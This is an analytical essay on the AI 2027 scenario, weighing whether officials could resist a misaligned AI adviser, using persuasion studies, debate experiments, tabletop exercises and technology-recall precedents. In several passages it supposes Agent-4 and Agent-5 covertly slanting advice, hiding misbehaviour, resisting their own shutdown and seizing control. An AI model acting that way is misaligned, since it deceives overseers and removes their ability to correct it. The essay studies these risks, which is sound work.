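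Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, those shifts would be swings of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The subject rarely came up during the eight weeks, even after the researchers added platform features to encourage it, and 40 per cent of the targeted users never saw a mention of it. But users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. The targeted users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

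This is the best experimental evidence for the critics, since much of what Agent-5 does is slip a slant into useful advice. The comparison is weakest on how much opportunity the AI has to persuade. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences naming basic income totalled 54 words, in the middle of a discussion about something else. A defence secretary in 2028 would ask Agent-5 directly about AI and China, probably every day, and often about facts he couldn't look up. That is closer to the open conversation, except that he would think the advice was neutral.

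Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could catch it by asking the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. Somebody could try this on Agent-5 in December 2027, perhaps by asking one copy to argue for a shutdown and another to argue against it, then having people outside the government judge whether both copies tried equally hard. Agent-5 would probably recognise the test, but it would still have to write a good argument for its own removal or be caught holding back.

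People don't always do what an adviser they trust recommends. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a charitable donation with an AI, with another person or with nobody. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations were the same in all three groups. AI can raise donations when instructed to. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told an AI to raise money for Save the Children, people who talked to it gave 15p more of a £1 bonus than people who talked to professional canvassers. Officials' fondness for Agent-5 is therefore weak evidence that it controls their decisions, and what it is trying to achieve matters more.

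An AI could also keep a government on course without planning to. In an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, participants said which way they were leaning before they consulted an AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that the advice was disproportionately sympathetic to that first inclination. A president who leaned towards racing China would hear good reasons to race. The same tendency would help a president who leaned towards stopping, and Agent-5 would have to suppress it in that case.

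None of these participants held public office, but an older experiment did involve officials. In 2021 the economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues reported that telling Brazilian mayors about research on letters reminding people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. This shows that officials can act on evidence someone else has picked for them. But the evidence was honest and the policy was cheap, so we can infer little about whether a minister would accept a dangerous recommendation.

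Warnings help people resist AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told participants that an AI might have instructions to persuade them and might present evidence selectively. Some also learned which side it would argue. The leaked memo gives officials in the race ending a similar warning, but it comes in October 2027, before they have met Agent-5, and by mid-2028 the people who issued it are no longer taken seriously.

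### Buterin's loyal advisers

Buterin wants officials to have a warning system that keeps working against a superintelligent persuader. In the essay that Kokotajlo reposted, he argues that each person should have a loyal AI, running on their own machine, that is only slightly less intelligent than the persuader and analyses what it tells them. His early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for rumours and dangerous links, and he thinks protection against scams would be a natural market for better ones.

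He admits that getting everyone to use such tools in time would be very difficult. But if everything important happens within one election cycle, it may be enough to give them to the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the decisions. In his experience, many of these people are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

Buterin also hopes for more fragmented media, and thinks the internet has been moving that way since Twitter lost its central place. Fragmentation would make it harder for one AI to control what the public hears. It would do less to stop an AI from swaying a few hundred officials through private advice, and it might keep a true warning from reaching everyone.

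Kokotajlo answers that the loyal advisers won't exist. In the race ending, he says, humanity "never figures out how to make AIs loyal to anyone". No rival company has an AI that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable as OpenBrain's, because DeepCent raced just as hard. Academics or a minor company might work out how to align a human-level AI during 2028, but that would be too late.

This is convincing if the adviser has to match Agent-5 in an open-ended argument, but less so if the adviser has a narrower job. If AI persuades mainly by making more claims than anyone can check, a much weaker AI could help by checking what it can against public sources and listing the rest as unverified. Agent-3 could probably do that, and so could the models that OpenBrain's competitors release in July 2027. An official could also insist on short memos and take a day to reply, which would remove the AI's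 speed advantage.

Those habits would show the official how much of the case rested on Agent-5's word, though they wouldn't expose a false intelligence report about Chinese weapons.

The rival's AI may not need to be fully loyal either. In the AI Futures Project's three-company scenario, the President uses one company's model to test another's. Even a misaligned rival could point out a false statement, which humans could then check for themselves. Buterin's proposal therefore looks most promising in late 2027, before any merger, while Washington still uses several companies' models.

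### Whether judges are harder to mislead

Courts already work a little like Buterin's scheme, with lawyers in place of the loyal AIs. Each side pays somebody to attack the other's case. Judges generally may not discuss a case privately with one party. Witnesses face cross-examination, and a side that offers expert testimony must show that the testimony is more likely than not to be reliable. Federal appeals courts limit a main brief to 13,000 words, which is useful against an opponent that relies on the volume of its arguments.

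A president has none of these protections unless he asks for them. He can hear Agent-5 alone, as often as he likes, and nobody has to tell him what it left out.

AI researchers have tested a method called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a human judge. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, and software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. The judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no help.

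In the discussion under Buterin's essay, Finnveden expects debate between AIs to stop working once they are far cleverer than the human judge. Some of what they know may be impossible for a human to check. An AI can also make an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows it is wrong but can't point to the flaw.

Courts are much easier to persuade when they hear from only one side, which happens most often in national security cases. The court that approves intelligence wiretaps usually hears only from the government. In 2016 and 2017 it authorised surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, four times. The Justice Department's inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. If the government's case for keeping Agent-5 rested on secret intelligence about China, a judge might see it in private, with nobody there to challenge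 it.

The adversarial system also assumes that the two sides think separately. In December 2027 this is still roughly true. AI 2027 doesn't mention judges among the people with access to Agent-5, and a private lawyer suing OpenBrain would have to work without it. After the public release in mid-2028, the plaintiff's lawyers, the government's lawyers and the judge's clerks could all be asking Agent-5 for help with the same case.

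A lawsuit in the first months of 2028 would therefore get the fairest hearing, if someone had grounds to bring one. Even then, Agent-5 might be able to prevent a ruling without misleading the judge, by advising the government to offer the plaintiff a generous settlement.

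## Warnings: whether institutions act before the evidence is conclusive

A president who had seen an AI kill people would be much harder to reassure than one who had only read a leaked memo. The writer shanzson, who took up Kokotajlo's challenge to write a rival scenario, predicts at least one incident so alarming that governments regulate advanced AI heavily and come close to banning it.

In shanzson's story, several such incidents happen in early 2028. A humanoid robot kills someone at home or at work, robots in the special economic zones go on killing sprees, and a military drone swarm hits the wrong target. Shanzson thinks any one of these would be enough to make institutions act. The Justice Department intervenes, OpenBrain pauses, and Congress makes safety tests compulsory. But even here, the President has told OpenBrain to carry on by mid-2028. A longer halt comes in 2029, after a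 new president has seized OpenBrain's models and a pandemic has pushed China into a deal.

Kokotajlo found this somewhat plausible for the period up to early 2028. He replied that being misaligned doesn't make an AI a psychopath. If it murdered a customer, people would shut it down and restrict its successors. Agent-4 would therefore try to make household robots and self-driving cars safe, and wouldn't fight humans until it expected to win.

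Shanzson answered that hackers or careless engineers could tamper with a robot, and that even a superintelligence can make mistakes. This is a better argument, because an accident doesn't require a motive. But if a hacked robot killed its owner, officials would look for the hacker and recall that type of robot, probably with Agent-5's help. They would have much less reason to withdraw Agent-5 itself. An incident is more likely to cause a reversal if people blame it on the AI's goals.

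### Accidents with weaker AIs

Agent-5 would take care not to cause such an incident, so the most likely source is an earlier AI that can do real damage but is bad at hiding it. If one did something terrible in the first half of 2027, the resulting laws and suspicions might still be in place when Agent-5 arrived. The AI Futures Project's three-company scenario roughly follows this pattern: four hospital deaths lead to compulsory testing, and a few months later the President shuts down Agent-4 on uncertain evidence.

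An early accident could also help Agent-5. Engineers would patch the weaker model that caused it, the bad behaviour would stop, and officials would conclude that patches work. They draw much the same conclusion in the race ending when OpenBrain's quick fixes make the warning signs about Agent-4 go away.

In an essay published by MIRI, Harms expects many early incidents and very little reaction to them. The essay describes bumbling AI agents loose on the internet by August 2027, earning money by flattering people and begging. Harms also distrusts stories in which a country suddenly "wakes up" to AI. The release of ChatGPT changed minds, but most people only came to believe that AI is probably important.

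The reaction to ChatGPT's release is a poor guide to how people would react to a disaster, because people mostly enjoyed it. An AI agent that begs is a nuisance, and a failed escape attempt has no victims. Harms may well be right that officials would dismiss those incidents but wrong about how they would react to a few dozen deaths.

### How players react in tabletop exercises

RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, has put a version of that question to officials in its Robot Insurgency exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025). Players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the President on national security. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own did it and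 are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

Every group wanted to shut down the infected machines and cut off vulnerable infrastructure. But the players didn't know which machines were vulnerable, and they doubted that the government could organise a large shutdown of privately owned equipment. Fear of further attacks made them more willing to accept disruptive measures.

They also wanted very different responses depending on who they blamed. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and prepared for a fight over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would have needed China's help to lock down networks, which they couldn't easily get while preparing to fight it. Officials would face the same difficulty after an early accident in AI 2027. China has stolen Agent-2 by then, so they might well blame Beijing first, and the accident could speed up the race.

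In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in a companion report, nobody has died. American intelligence learns that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach human-level general AI within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has already reached that level and asks for government support. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Those who mainly feared falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold China back, while those who worried more about safety would have given up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing. This scenario is closer to the choice the Oversight Committee faces in October 2027, and the players split as the committee does.

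*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France acted as a cabinet while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional state-funded model, for cyberattacks. The officials had to decide whether to act against the model's developer. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of the danger, and restraining the developer would mean admitting that the government had made a mistake. A second company then released an equally capable model for anyone to download, which removed most of their leverage.

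The AI Futures Project's game starts earlier and lets players change the course of AI development. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI. Another player was the President, and another represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler rolled dice to determine his AI's values, and the result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

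Another player took part in two runs with unusual instructions. In the first, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the worried and competent government, while everyone else behaved as the organisers expected. The AIs won easily because China had little to offer a leading country that didn't fear a takeover. The instructions for whoever plays the President may matter more than anything the other players do.

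In Intelligence Rising, a separate game, teams play governments and AI companies. A full game takes about four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), and one of the game's creators said attempts to shorten it hadn't worked. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the facilitators' experience and stresses that races are destabilising and that much depends on international cooperation.

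TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris whose 12 players included former officials and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The teams kept putting resources into more capable AI instead of safety research. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model wiped out humanity.

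| Exercise | Runs | Players | Whether they slowed or stopped AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in all, 17 of them current or former officials | All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 per run | Players disagreed; no count |
| RAND Europe | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials per run | No count; time lost deciding whether it was a crisis |
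| AI Futures Project | More than 30 | 8 to 14 per run, including AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists | No count; most runs reach superintelligence |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 by October 2024 | Usually four teams | No count; races are common |

Harms asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how his games end. The AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have published any, and its description of the game includes no counts. A count of the runs in which players slowed down or shut off an AI, with the reason for each, would make the games much more useful as evidence.

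Even that count would be imprecise. Suppose players stopped the AI in 6 of 30 runs. If the runs were a fair sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 37 per cent. But they aren't a fair sample of how governments behave, because someone who spends an afternoon playing probably takes AI risk more seriously than the average cabinet member, and doesn't lose an election or a company by stopping. The organisers also decide how hard a shutdown is. One participant in the AI Futures Project's game wished that the outcome depended less on quick decisions by the person running it.

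TIME points out that the designers of Intelligence Rising expect powerful AI soon, think it is very likely to be dangerous, and wrote the rules accordingly. Ross Gruetzemacher, who ran the Paris game, wanted players to leave with a visceral sense of how fast things can go wrong. Extinction in such a game is therefore weak evidence that real governments would fail.

Games are better at showing what players would need but lack. The RAND groups couldn't tell who had attacked them or which machines to switch off, and the Europeans had no independent way to assess the model. RAND's Rich Girven, reporting on 52 runs of nine scenarios, says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has now run hundreds of simulations, so some officials will at least have thought about these problems before a real crisis.

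Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he started a similar exercise in 2022. Officials in the White House Situation Room played out American and Chinese moves in an AI race. He wouldn't say how it ended.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and Vioxx

Governments and companies have reversed course on other technologies while the evidence was still uncertain. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued instructions for pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

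On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed on the 12th. That day the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, and Boeing's chief executive assured President Trump by phone that it was safe. On the 13th, new satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in the same way, and the United States grounded the MAX too.

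The United States reversed course and grounded the Boeing 737 MAX 135 days after the first crash and three days after the second. The reversal took a second crash, a visible link between the two, and foreign regulators acting first. Once the MAX was grounded, Boeing had to show that it was safe, and the FAA didn't let it fly again for 20 months. An AI company whose model had been switched off might also have to show that the model was safe, which would greatly help the safety team.

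The painkiller Vioxx stayed in use for much longer after the first clear warning. In March 2000 its maker, Merck, learned from a trial that people taking it had about four times as many heart attacks as people taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart, and nobody could rule this out because the trial had no placebo group. In April 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration added information about the risk to the label, and doctors went on prescribing Vioxx. Another trial then found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, four and a half years after the first warning, by which time about 20 million Americans had taken it.

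The evidence against Agent-4 looks more like the first Vioxx trial than the second MAX crash, because it is worrying but has an innocent explanation that suits the company. A second trial, with a placebo group, settled the matter for Vioxx, and in the slowdown ending researchers run a better experiment on Agent-4 by questioning isolated copies. Waiting made the evidence clearer for both Vioxx and the MAX, as the second trial produced results and crash investigators found more wreckage. But if OpenBrain waits, Agent-4 gets better at hiding what it is doing and designs the next AI, so an official who follows the usual rule of waiting for conclusive evidence may never get it.

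Scientists have sometimes paused research before anyone was harmed. In July 1974, about a year after scientists at a conference had raised the danger, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to put off certain genetic engineering experiments. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. This is a good precedent for the critics, but the field had little money in it at the time and no rival power was close behind.

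How sure officials need to be before they stop depends on how bad they think the consequences of stopping would be. Suppose a member of the Oversight Committee thinks there is an even chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, and an even chance that it would kill everyone if it were, which makes the chance of extinction 25 per cent. Suppose also that a pause would remove this danger but certainly give China the lead. The member should vote to pause if they think Chinese dominance would be a tenth as bad as extinction, but to continue if they think it would be half as bad. The six who vote to keep using Agent-4 might therefore have believed much of the memo.

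### Delays and dismissals at AI companies in 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work on safety grounds. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In mid-November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

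OpenAI acted on test results without waiting for a disaster. That counts against the idea that a racing company will always explain such results away. But a delay of a few weeks is a fairly small setback. Shelving a release also doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally, and Agent-4 doesn't need a public release to build Agent-5.

Anthropic's decision is closer to what the worried researchers at OpenBrain want. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first big stage of building a model, by at least six weeks and would use the time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

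The delay may not achieve much. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, published in December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The small effect isn't very surprising, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and other companies haven't stopped.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. The same wait would directly affect OpenBrain, where each AI helps build the next. It would be much harder to stick to in September 2027, when OpenBrain would lose about two years of algorithmic progress by waiting two weeks and DeepCent is only two months behind.

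OpenAI also announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

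Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. In the race ending, a whistleblower gets the safety team's memo to Congress and the public. Without the leak, there might have been no Oversight Committee.

Axios reported on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow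 down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

This is rather like October 2027 in AI 2027, but with more companies involved and less political uproar so far. OpenBrain misses Anthropic's point about internal models.

None of these decisions took access, powers or hardware away from an AI that already had them, so they were pauses rather than reversals. OpenAI declined to release a model, and Anthropic paused some of its work. The companies chose these delays themselves and can end them whenever they like. Still, Anthropic paused without an incident to prompt it and with OpenAI close behind, which makes OpenBrain's refusal to slow down look a little less inevitable.

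### The proposal for a negotiated slowdown

In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and four co-authors published *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which governments act in time. Decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived. The US government becomes convinced that the situation is getting out of control after several "Mythos moments", a reference to the Anthropic model whose hacking skills worried the White House in spring 2026.

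The two powers then agree to a slowdown that each can verify. Companies in several countries build more capable AI gradually and share nearly everything about it except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that outside groups could then "check the AI company's homework". The economy could still double every year during the slowdown, according to a summary of his July interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

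The authors call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, though they think it is "plausible enough to aim for". Scott Alexander calls it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A*. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen.

*AI 2027* argues that governments could slow AI down if they acted early, but that they probably won't. In *AI 2040*, both governments act after scares that the AIs of the time were too weak or too careless to prevent, and before they have a superintelligent adviser to talk them out of it. This is quite close to what shanzson expects. The main difference is that shanzson's incidents happen in 2028, when Agent-5 is already advising the President.

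Governments might also need to be more worried to keep a deal than to sign one. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement considered what would happen if American and Chinese researchers, working together in secret, found a way to build superintelligence with very little computing power. Either government could then run a superintelligence without the other knowing, so each would have to fear misalignment enough to hold back even though its rival might be cheating.

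One sceptical reader of the plan committed in advance to supporting some kind of international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10 per cent, put more than 20 per cent of workers out of a job, or created a proven security threat far worse than Mythos. Choosing thresholds early is sensible, and doing so would have helped the European officials. But in the race ending, the economy is only taking off in December 2027, and the big job losses come in 2028. Only the security threat is likely to appear while Agent-4 is still the most capable AI at OpenBrain.
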